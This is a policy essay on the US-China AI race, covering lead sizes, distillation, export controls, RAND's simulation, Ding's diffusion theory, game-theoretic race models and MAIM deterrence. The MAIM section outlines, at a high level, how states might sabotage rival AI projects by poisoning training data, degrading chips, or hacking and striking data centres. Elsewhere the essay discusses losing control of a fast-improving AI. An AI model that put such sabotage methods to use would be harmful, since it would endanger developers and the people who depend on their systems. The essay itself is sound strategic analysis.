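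The frontier may have sped up in 2026. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. But it also estimates that the frontier had risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The difference could be because the frontier has risen faster this year, or because it rises in jumps.

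Nobody has settled how many months of lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China how far ahead was far enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

### What narrows a lead

A follower has an easier task than a leader because it knows what is possible and can often learn how it was done. Much AI research is public, and according to Abiri, developers openly released about two-thirds of the new general-purpose models of 2023. Training methods also get cheaper. A model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, so a follower that waited could match it with a tenth of the money. But the leader can use the cheaper methods too, and spend the savings on a bigger model.

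The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so open-weight models help China catch up less than people often assume. They mainly narrow China's lead over everyone else and let American companies study Chinese methods.

Distillation can narrow the American lead by letting Chinese developers train their models on American models' replies. Replies that include the model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how to reach an answer as well as what it is. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models aggressively and maliciously. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences. The next few Chinese releases should give some idea of how much distillation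 mattered, because they should fall further behind American models if it mattered a lot.

Theft would close the gap faster. A spy who copied a model's weights, its adjustable numbers, would have the whole model. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), cites a five-level security scale whose highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People generally place AI companies at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take far more than a few months. The thief would still need chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it. A stolen model also goes out of date, though a thief who succeeded once might steal a newer one.

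Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and the law does not stop them from using their general skills. Abiri noted that 47% of the top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. China could benefit if those working in the United States went home, but so far most have stayed. Qian found that 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. A few prominent people have returned, including Moonshot's chief executive, but on balance the movement of researchers still favours the United States.

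### What widens it

More compute lets a company train larger models, try more ideas and serve more customers, who then pay for more compute. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. China's Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but even allowing for that growth and the different dates, Anthropic has hundreds of times as much revenue to reinvest. Chinese state funds make up some of the difference, but no one has a good figure for how much.

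China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. People often cite this as its hidden advantage, but Qian replied that electricity is not what China lacks. Cheap power helps it run less efficient chips but does not make up for having too few advanced ones. In a Tom's Hardware comparison with Huawei's next AI chip, Nvidia's can do roughly 17 to 25 times as many simple calculations per second and has twice the memory. Huawei would have to make many more chips to provide the same compute.

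Export controls are meant to preserve that difference. Chinese companies got round them in part by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which the older rules did not prevent. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Tom's Hardware cited reports that Z.ai had postponed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region had idle capacity. The idle capacity suggests that the tighter rules are having an effect, but the size of that effect won't be clear for at least one generation of Chinese models.

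Abiri doubted that export controls could preserve a lead for long. He cited a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that controls had hurt innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. DeepSeek made its 2025 breakthrough with chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. But patents and research budgets don't show that China can make enough good chips, and the figures for Huawei suggest it still cannot. Controls probably hold China back for now, but they also give it a stronger reason to build an industry that does not need American chips.

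Finally, the automated AI research that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expected could widen a modest lead without any further advantage in money or talent.

### RAND's simulation

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would last. Its model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, that compete in AI capability, use of AI across the economy, and compute. In some runs the follower catches up because technology spreads or because the leader cannot invest its gains quickly enough. In others the gap is self-reinforcing, and the follower becomes less and less able to close it.

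Three feedback loops can widen the gap. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research. The second is a development flywheel, in which wide use of AI produces data from real work, the data improve the models, and better models have more uses. The third is a hardware moat, in which a bloc invests its extra income from AI in compute, which brings in still more income. The hardware moat can work even when the technology spreads fairly freely, because a follower may know how to build the models but be unable to afford enough chips.

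The RAND author ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions. A run counted as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. According to the author's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, between 40% and 60% of runs were decisive, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how easily capital could move. Faster AI research played a part in 96% of the decisive runs. Only 82 runs were decisive without it, nearly all through the hardware moat, and the flywheel alone almost never produced a decisive lead.

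The median time to reach a decisive advantage was about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, though a few of those runs took only three.

The author then let the follower respond once it could see the income gap. In one version, the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its ability to expand. In another, it limited the spread of the leader's technology, which weakened the flywheel. Weak measures taken early did better than strong ones taken late, and a policy that worked when the leader was twice as rich could fail when it was five or ten times as rich. Even when the leader was five times as rich, the first response prevented a decisive result in more than 90% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the runs with one. A follower would therefore need to know which mechanism was driving the leader's growth while there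 was still little evidence to go on.

The 40% to 60% figure is the share of the author's chosen combinations of assumptions in which the leader won, not the probability that a leader will win. A different range of assumptions would give a different share. The model leaves out allies and other countries that might trade with the follower. It also measures income, not military power, and North Korea's defiance of far richer countries shows that income does not always bring military power. The simulation is better evidence about what a lasting lead would depend on. Nearly every decisive run required AI to accelerate its own development, so doubt that this will happen is also a reason to doubt that a lead would become permanent.

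### A rival one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned whether first place would bring dominance. They imagined AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. It might take level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15, whereas people who want to race to AGI seem to assume that at some level the leader can dominate everyone below it, even a rival one level behind. Very advanced AI could therefore overwhelm today's armed forces and still fail against a country with almost the same AI. Such a country would have similar defences and could steal or distil the leader's model. If it fell too far behind, it might turn to sabotage.

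Abiri reached a similar conclusion from the record so far, arguing that an advantage that disappears within months cannot justify giving up safety rules to get it. His evidence does show that particular achievements spread quickly. But in the three years Epoch AI measured, the United States kept moving ahead while China caught up with its earlier models. The US lead therefore stayed at about seven months, even though each new capability was exclusive for only about that long. A lead like that gives some benefit to a government that can use a new capability at once, but almost none to one that needs two years to buy and install a model.

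The reply to both arguments depends on AI research speeding up. Suppose research becomes five times as fast for any country whose models reach a certain level, and the United States reaches it seven months before China. In those seven months, the United States makes as much progress as it would have made in 35 months at the old rate. Its lead is still seven months, but its advantage in task length rises from a factor of 3.4 to about 430. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's terms, China goes from one step behind to many steps behind. If China had too few chips to speed up its own research as much, it would fall further behind even after reaching the same level.

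Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen. Better AI might find more efficient ways to train its successors, and those successors might find better ones still. This depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and on how much research has to wait for experiments that use scarce compute. If it did happen, their point about theft would matter even more, since a single stolen model could give the follower progress that would once have taken years.

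## Does it matter more to invent first or to use widely?

A country whose AI models are seven months ahead of its rivals' may still need years to make good use of them in its factories, hospitals and armed forces. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that this slower process of adoption has decided which countries became great powers. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* makes the fullest case that a country can come out ahead without inventing the most.

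### Ding's theory

Ding argues against the theory of leading sectors. According to that theory, a great invention creates a few fast-growing industries, and the country that dominates them early earns close to monopoly profits, outgrows its rivals and becomes the leading power. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, writes that great powers have risen through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Governments that accept this theory worry about research budgets, star scientists and inventions leaking abroad.

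Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies and how far they spread. Ding and Dafoe (2021) list three characteristics of such a technology in *Engines of Power*. It keeps improving for a long time, it has many different uses in many industries, and its full benefits come only when other technologies change along with it. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things, so they lack the second characteristic.

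Electric motors show why the third characteristic delays the gains from a new technology. Steam-powered factories had one central engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which also required better machine tools.

Thousands of firms have to make changes like these, so the benefits arrive decades after the invention. They go mainly to the country that makes the changes most widely, whether or not it invented the technology. Ding attributes some countries' greater success at this to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to a particular business. This took the form of evening lectures at mechanics' institutes in the first industrial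 revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tested the theory on three historical cases. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) summarised and criticised them in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*.

People often attribute Britain's rise during the first industrial revolution to its dominance in textiles and steam engines. Ding argues that mechanisation spread through many British industries because the country had many mechanical and civil engineers, and because trade associations supported them and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Many important inventions also came from Britain, so this case does not show clearly whether inventing first or using widely matters more.

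The second case shows this better. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists and a strong system of scientific education, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through American manufacturing and raised productivity throughout the sector. American firms also applied basic chemical processes in many more industries than German firms did. Ding uses the case to argue that a country can become the leading power while trailing another in invention.

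Japan won the leading sectors in the 1980s, when its companies dominated consumer electronics. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. Computers spread faster and further through the American economy, including its service industries, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen found this case especially persuasive because the leading-sector theory predicts a change of leadership that did not happen. Ding also compared many countries statistically, looking at software engineering skills and the spread of computers.

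He concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because it can employ computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he argues that American security officials are preparing for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon".

### Objections and Ding's reply

Drezner accepted that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors, but doubted that the theory was much use for planning. People can easily identify a general-purpose technology afterwards, but may not be able to beforehand. If green energy turned out to have wider uses than AI, a country that had trained engineers for AI might have trained the wrong ones. A change in the balance of power would also begin decades before anyone could see it, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Drezner also complained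 that the book leaves out politics, although spreading a technology creates losers who will resist it.

Ding answered that researchers can make reasonable guesses in advance. One of them, Sergio Petralia, counts how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Ding conceded more on politics, where spreading a technology brings a small benefit to many people, while subsidies for a leading industry have a few big winners who lobby for them. He suggested that decentralised education systems may respond faster to demand for new skills, but he has not tested this. He was less sympathetic about planning, since he thinks his job is to explain how technology affects power and the government's job is to act on it. The government could at least stop turning away Chinese students who might become American AI engineers.

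Wei and Solingen raised the harder problem that Ding does not specify which kinds of school or training are effective, so he risks judging a country's institutions good because the technology spread there. Ding acknowledged this gap. It matters most for his forecast about AI, which depends on judging American and Chinese institutions before anyone knows how widely AI will spread in each country.

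The historical argument relies heavily on Japan, and David Kang questioned that case. He thought Japan had too few people to match the American economy and had failed to reform its own. China has four times the American population, so it could equal American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replied that a large population is expensive to look after, and that power depends on both total output and output per person. In the early 1990s Japan reached 71% of American output and about 85% of American output per person. China now has about 65% of American output, but only roughly 16% of American output per person. But Ding's two figures for Japan seem to use different ways of converting yen into dollars. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of the output per person would give it only a little over 40% of the total, rather than 71%. The strength of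 his reply depends on which conversion is right.

Victor Seow, a historian of technology, asked who decides what counts as successful use of a technology, and by what measure. Systems that look impressive from a distance are often patchy, and people tend to overstate them.

### How widely the United States and China use AI

Seow's question matters in practice for AI because published figures for the number of users in China differ by a factor of about four. *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (Zhang, 2026) gives the official count for the end of that year, equal to 42.8% of the population. *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the count had passed 700 million by June 2026, more than 50% of the population. Microsoft's estimate for early 2026, 16.4% of working-age people, comes to only about 160 million.

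Microsoft probably undercounts AI users in China because its data cover parts of the country poorly, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The official Chinese count may be too high because the government wants adoption to rise. The Wire China (2026) reported that the Communist Party's Central Committee had called for more AI in industry, public health and social governance, and that Chinese adoption was still well below the American level.

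American figures for businesses vary just as much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) put the share of firms using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025, based on the Census Bureau's survey. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reported 78%, based on a survey of executives from about the same time. The executives' survey counted any current use, while the Census survey includes very small firms, which use AI less than others (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The Census figure for early May 2026 was 19.8%.

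Comparisons that apply one method to both countries are older but more useful. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects several.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, July 2024 | 65% | 83% | SAS and Coleman Parkes, in CSIS |
| Organisations using AI, March 2025 | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | McKinsey, in CSIS |
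| Working-age people using generative AI, early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | Microsoft |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | CSIS |

China has a clear advantage in robots, but most factory robots repeat fixed movements and do not need a frontier model. The United States is well ahead in cloud computing, which firms need in order to run AI at scale. People can use figures like these to support almost any conclusion. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI. A month later, The Wire China reported the opposite.

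Both theories currently imply that the United States should stay on top, the leading-sector view because American companies have the best models and most of the compute, and Ding's because the country has more of the engineers who can put AI to use. The United States' 21st place in Microsoft's ranking is weak evidence against Ding's view, since every country above it has a much smaller economy.

The two theories would predict different outcomes if the official Chinese figures were right and Chinese firms were using AI productively. Ding's theory would predict that China gains on the United States over the coming decades, even if its models stayed seven months behind, while the leading-sector theory would still predict that it loses. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that Chinese policy already treats the contest as a marathon. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial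 revolution*, doubt China's prospects for a different reason. China suffers from weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices, so firms that used AI to produce more might struggle to sell the extra output.

The number of users is weak evidence of productivity, which is what Ding cares about. In the official Chinese survey, 76% of AI users used it to answer questions, which may or may not help them at work. The executives in the NBER survey reported only small effects on productivity and employment so far. Ding would expect small effects this early, but this also means nobody could show he is wrong about AI for many years.

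A country also doesn't need its own frontier model to benefit from one. The American company Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, so it gets some of the value of a Chinese invention.

### If AI can do the work of adoption

Wei and Solingen asked whether AI is a special case because it can help companies adopt it. A frontier model can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and do some of the work of engineers the company lacks, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If AI is a special case, the engineers Ding emphasizes would matter less, because a country short of them could rent AI to do their work. Countries would then differ mainly in the quality of their models and the number of chips they had to run them, and the United States leads in both.

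Programming offers the best evidence for this. On GitHub, its site for sharing software, Microsoft counted 83,000 code changes proposed by AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. But programming is an unusually easy case because the work is already digital and automatic tests can quickly show whether a change works. American firms also still needed engineers. They employed about 2.2 million software developers in 2025, a record and 8.5% more than the year before.

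In most other work, adoption includes steps that a model cannot take for the organisation, such as opening up confidential records, buying new machinery, accepting liability for mistakes and persuading people to give up their old jobs. Pruet and colleagues estimated that America's AI chips could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They thought AI output on that scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were too weak or because people had not learned how to use them. In the second case, they compared people to the early factory owners who simply swapped one engine for another.

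A lead in AI could also be valuable without wide use if AI speeds up research. Faster research played a part in nearly every decisive run of RAND's simulation. Ding's historical cases cannot rule this out, because none involves a technology that could do research. But factories would still have to turn discoveries outside software into products, and his argument would apply to that step.

### Armed forces and security agencies

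Ding and Dafoe applied the theory to armed forces, using electricity as their example. Engineers developed the dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884, but military uses were still multiplying in the 1920s and 1930s. These uses included searchlights, wireless, submarine propulsion and the aiming of guns. Electricity also made factories more productive, so countries could build more weapons of every kind.

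Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it lacked the electrical industry to build on this. It took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Ding and Dafoe also compared the two countries' submarine programmes to check whether Russia's difficulty was with electricity or with new technology in general. They conclude that an armed force needs a strong civilian industry to exploit a general-purpose technology. Other scholars expect such technologies to help weaker countries catch up, because private companies develop them and sell them cheaply.

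The experienced people Pruet and colleagues interviewed often named adoption as the decisive factor for AI, though they were giving opinions rather than measurements. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, said that AI's military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process". He compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but did not yet feel convinced by it, which is why the researchers want places where officers can practise with the models.

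The delay comes from several steps that mostly have to happen in order. A navy that wants a model to help its crews interpret sonar first needs money, often from a budget drafted a year or more earlier, and then a contract. Specialists have to check that the model runs on a secret network, does not leak the data it handles there and is hard for an enemy to fool. Crews must train with it. Commanders must also write doctrine, the rules for how forces fight, to cover when a crew should trust the model over its own judgement. These steps all have good reasons, since a mistake could sink a ship. But a new frontier model appears about every two weeks, so the one the navy chose will be old before the crews have finished training.

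The lead that counts for a government is its lead in use, which equals its lead in models plus the time its rival takes to absorb a model, minus the time it needs to do the same. If the United States is seven months ahead in models, but its armed forces need 18 months to absorb a new one and China's need nine, its lead in use is 7 + 9 − 18, or minus two months. China would then have the same capability in service two months earlier. If both needed 18 months, the United States would keep its seven-month lead, because a slow government loses its lead only when its rival is quicker.

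Even when both armed forces are slow to adopt new AI models, the delay puts them at a disadvantage. At the current pace, an 18-month-old model can handle tasks only about a twenty-third as long as the newest one can. A hacking group without the procedures that delay the armed forces could be using far better AI than either of them.

In this example, the United States would gain nine months by absorbing models as fast as China, but only five by extending its lead in models from seven months to twelve. In arguing for a longer lead, Anthropic assumes that governments can field some new military capabilities within weeks, a much more optimistic view than Danzig's.

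There is much less evidence on how fast the two armed forces absorb AI than on how fast firms do, because both governments keep a lot of it secret. Chinese strategists call the process *zhinenghua*, or "intelligentisation", but the use of a word in doctrine does not show that units have working systems. The American memorandum of June 2026 ordered agencies to obtain the best frontier models without delay, which suggests that the White House thought they were taking too long. Buying models faster would shorten only one of the steps in adopting them. Agencies could save more time by approving a system once and then replacing the model inside it as better ones came out, although each new model can fail in new ways and would still need some testing.

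## How would rivals respond to a country that pulls ahead?

Rivals may respond while a country with better AI is still working out how to use it. They can speed up their own programmes, sabotage the leader's, or offer a deal in which both sides slow down. Their choice depends partly on what they believe the leader could do to them, whether or not they are right.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the basic problem the security dilemma. When a state takes steps to protect itself, those steps make other states less safe, and these states respond in kind. All of them can end up worse off even if none wanted to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than missiles. Tests of its abilities are also imprecise, so two governments could look at the same models and each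 conclude that it would win a war.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives in which nobody knows what rivals have, so getting through it quickly and openly may be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is itself the danger because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but countries that fear each other have good reasons to hide what they are doing.

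### When racing is the best choice

Game theorists describe such choices with payoffs, numbers that show how good each outcome is for a player. The table gives the payoffs to one of two identical states. The first set comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use it to present the view they oppose. The second comes from Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The numbers are only illustrations.

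| Outcome | Payoff if racing is fairly safe | Payoff if racing endangers both |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This state races, the rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| This state holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if it races). Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. In the second column, a state should race only if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because both states would hold back if each were confident that the other would too.

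Holding back can be a country's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will do the same. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above one half.

The belief that the winner takes everything makes racing alone more attractive to states and holding back alone more frightening. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. A state that pauses to work on safety while its rival carries on becomes less secure by this measure, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the formula almost guarantees this result because it leaves out the harm from an AI that nobody controls.

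*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that harm. In its model, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that causes a loss of C.

A simplified version of their model shows why W, the gap in value between winning and coming second, matters. Suppose winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a half chance of winning, so the pause is worth 1 − W/2 to each. Suppose a state that races alone always wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), racing alone is better unless a catastrophe is at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold falls to 1.3 at W = 0.7, and at W = 0.3 racing alone is never better.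 A leader can therefore make its rival more willing to pause by persuading it that second place is survivable. American promises of a decisive and enduring advantage over all adversaries make rivals less willing to pause.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that expects to lose the race might try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think governments would do so, as they explain in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt chaired the US commission that called for American leadership in 2021, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They argue that a state that built superintelligence could dominate the others, and that if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not attempt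 it. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

A rival state could escalate in steps. Its intelligence agencies would begin by spying on developers' messages, phones and buildings. Covert sabotage would come next. An insider might tamper with training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might blame bad luck. After that, the state could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then fire missiles at the building or its power plant. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

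Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing how states would behave, not calling for attacks, although they do want states to get better at sabotaging AI projects by hacking. They also want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They say states should build data centres far from cities and should not try to make them invulnerable. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

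MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the loser of a winner-takes-all race could not respond afterward. Under MAIM, a rival must therefore act before the leader wins, based on its own estimate of how close that is.

### Would sabotage work?

That estimate could be badly wrong. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that developers might hide data centres or spread training across many sites. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, finds the plan for inspections circular, because a state needs a believable threat to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

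Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They say that most AI companies have such lax security that a well-resourced state could get at their information, and that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily out of reach of missiles. They also expect that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. MIRI observes, however, that developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, so a spy who read all their messages might not be able to either.

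Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restore the last good version of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never halted them. MIRI concludes that mere delay would not deter a state hoping to dominate the world. But a delay could still be very useful to a rival. If the American lead is about seven months, sabotage that delayed American developers by seven months would erase it, as long as the United States did not do the same to China.

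Retaliation is a bigger obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Iran has already targeted data centres with drones, as Clancy and Naugle (2026) note in *AI Sovereignty*, but a nuclear power that struck another's data centres would be taking a far greater risk than Iran did.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that tries would also have to pay to protect its project, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on threatening to punish the country as well as to destroy its project. MIRI warns that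 threats of punishment carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

States would also need some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose fully automated AI research as the trigger, for example 10,000 copies of a model each working at 100 times human speed. Critics reply that automation will happen gradually, so no single step will seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think vague limits can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while it is much harder to tell when researchers have handed over the last of their work to AI. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already have started that process.

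Oscar Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He thought there was then a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, but MIRI's objections give little reason for a much higher estimate.

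The United States could also refuse to accept MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would protect and conceal American projects and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. This would preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory, but it would also make China more afraid and less well informed.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, a race makes three disasters more likely.

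A rival might go to war, because a country that expects permanent defeat has good reason to attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely at this scale. Or the rival might think it could win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Spying does not remove the danger either, because China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal the research, and the United States loses its lead if China can.

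Loss of control also becomes more likely, because an AI would probably have to improve very fast to get far enough ahead of its competitors to defeat every army, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Such an AI would also be the worst one to lose control of. Finally, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

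A defender of racing could argue that China would be alarmed but would not attack, because American nuclear weapons would still deter it during the project. China might also recognise the danger too late to respond. Delaney notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that current kinds of AI model will lead to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman would say that the United States has no need to race against a country that is not racing. But a country that does not yet see the danger may race later, which gives the leader a reason to use the time before it does.

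Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that slowing down might do little to reduce the risk of losing control, because safety researchers need better models both to study and to help with their work. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it decides to build. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

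A defender might also trust courts, Congress and competing companies to restrain whoever controlled the AI, or think the danger they posed was smaller than that of Chinese domination. The easiest way out of the trap is to drop the first assumption and seek only a useful lead, as Anthropic does, though this removes much of the reason to treat the race as an emergency.

### What Beijing and America's allies have done

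Donald Trump has summed up the American view as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China has not so far acted as if it agreed, and Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying them. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that none had been sold. A government would be unlikely to turn away good chips if it thought it was months from permanent defeat. It might do so if it expected a long contest and wanted its own chipmakers to have customers. Graylin reports that Beijing has also pushed leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

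Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

In diplomacy, China has presented itself as the more cooperative power. In July 2025, the same month the United States released its AI action plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Such proposals require little of China, and they appeal to countries that worry about depending on the United States. Direct agreement between China and the United States has been much narrower. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Graylin complained in 2026 that the United States could not manage the risks of AI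 while refusing to talk to the other country building it.

Some of America's allies are trying to depend less on its data centres, though they have no wish to sabotage them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Allies split over the summit's declaration, which China and most European governments signed but Britain and the United States declined to sign. Washington's 2026 order to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models gave allies another reason to want their own. Clancy and Naugle compare a country that relies on foreign AI infrastructure to an air force that flies from another country's airfields and can lose access to them at any time.

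## What do intelligence agencies do with frontier models?

Intelligence agencies use frontier models mainly to help analysts search large collections of documents, summarise the results and write drafts. A few agencies also use the newest models to look for weaknesses in computer networks. Most of the public evidence comes from officials' speeches, which often mix current work with hopes for the future, and from journalists' anonymous sources. American agencies supply most of this evidence because they talk about the subject most, but other countries' agencies may use the models just as much.

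### Translating and sorting intercepts

Machine translation is the oldest of these uses. The NSA has used machine transcription and translation for about a decade, according to one of its officials. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reported that the CIA also used older language software for translation. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists translation among the CIA's 2025 projects.

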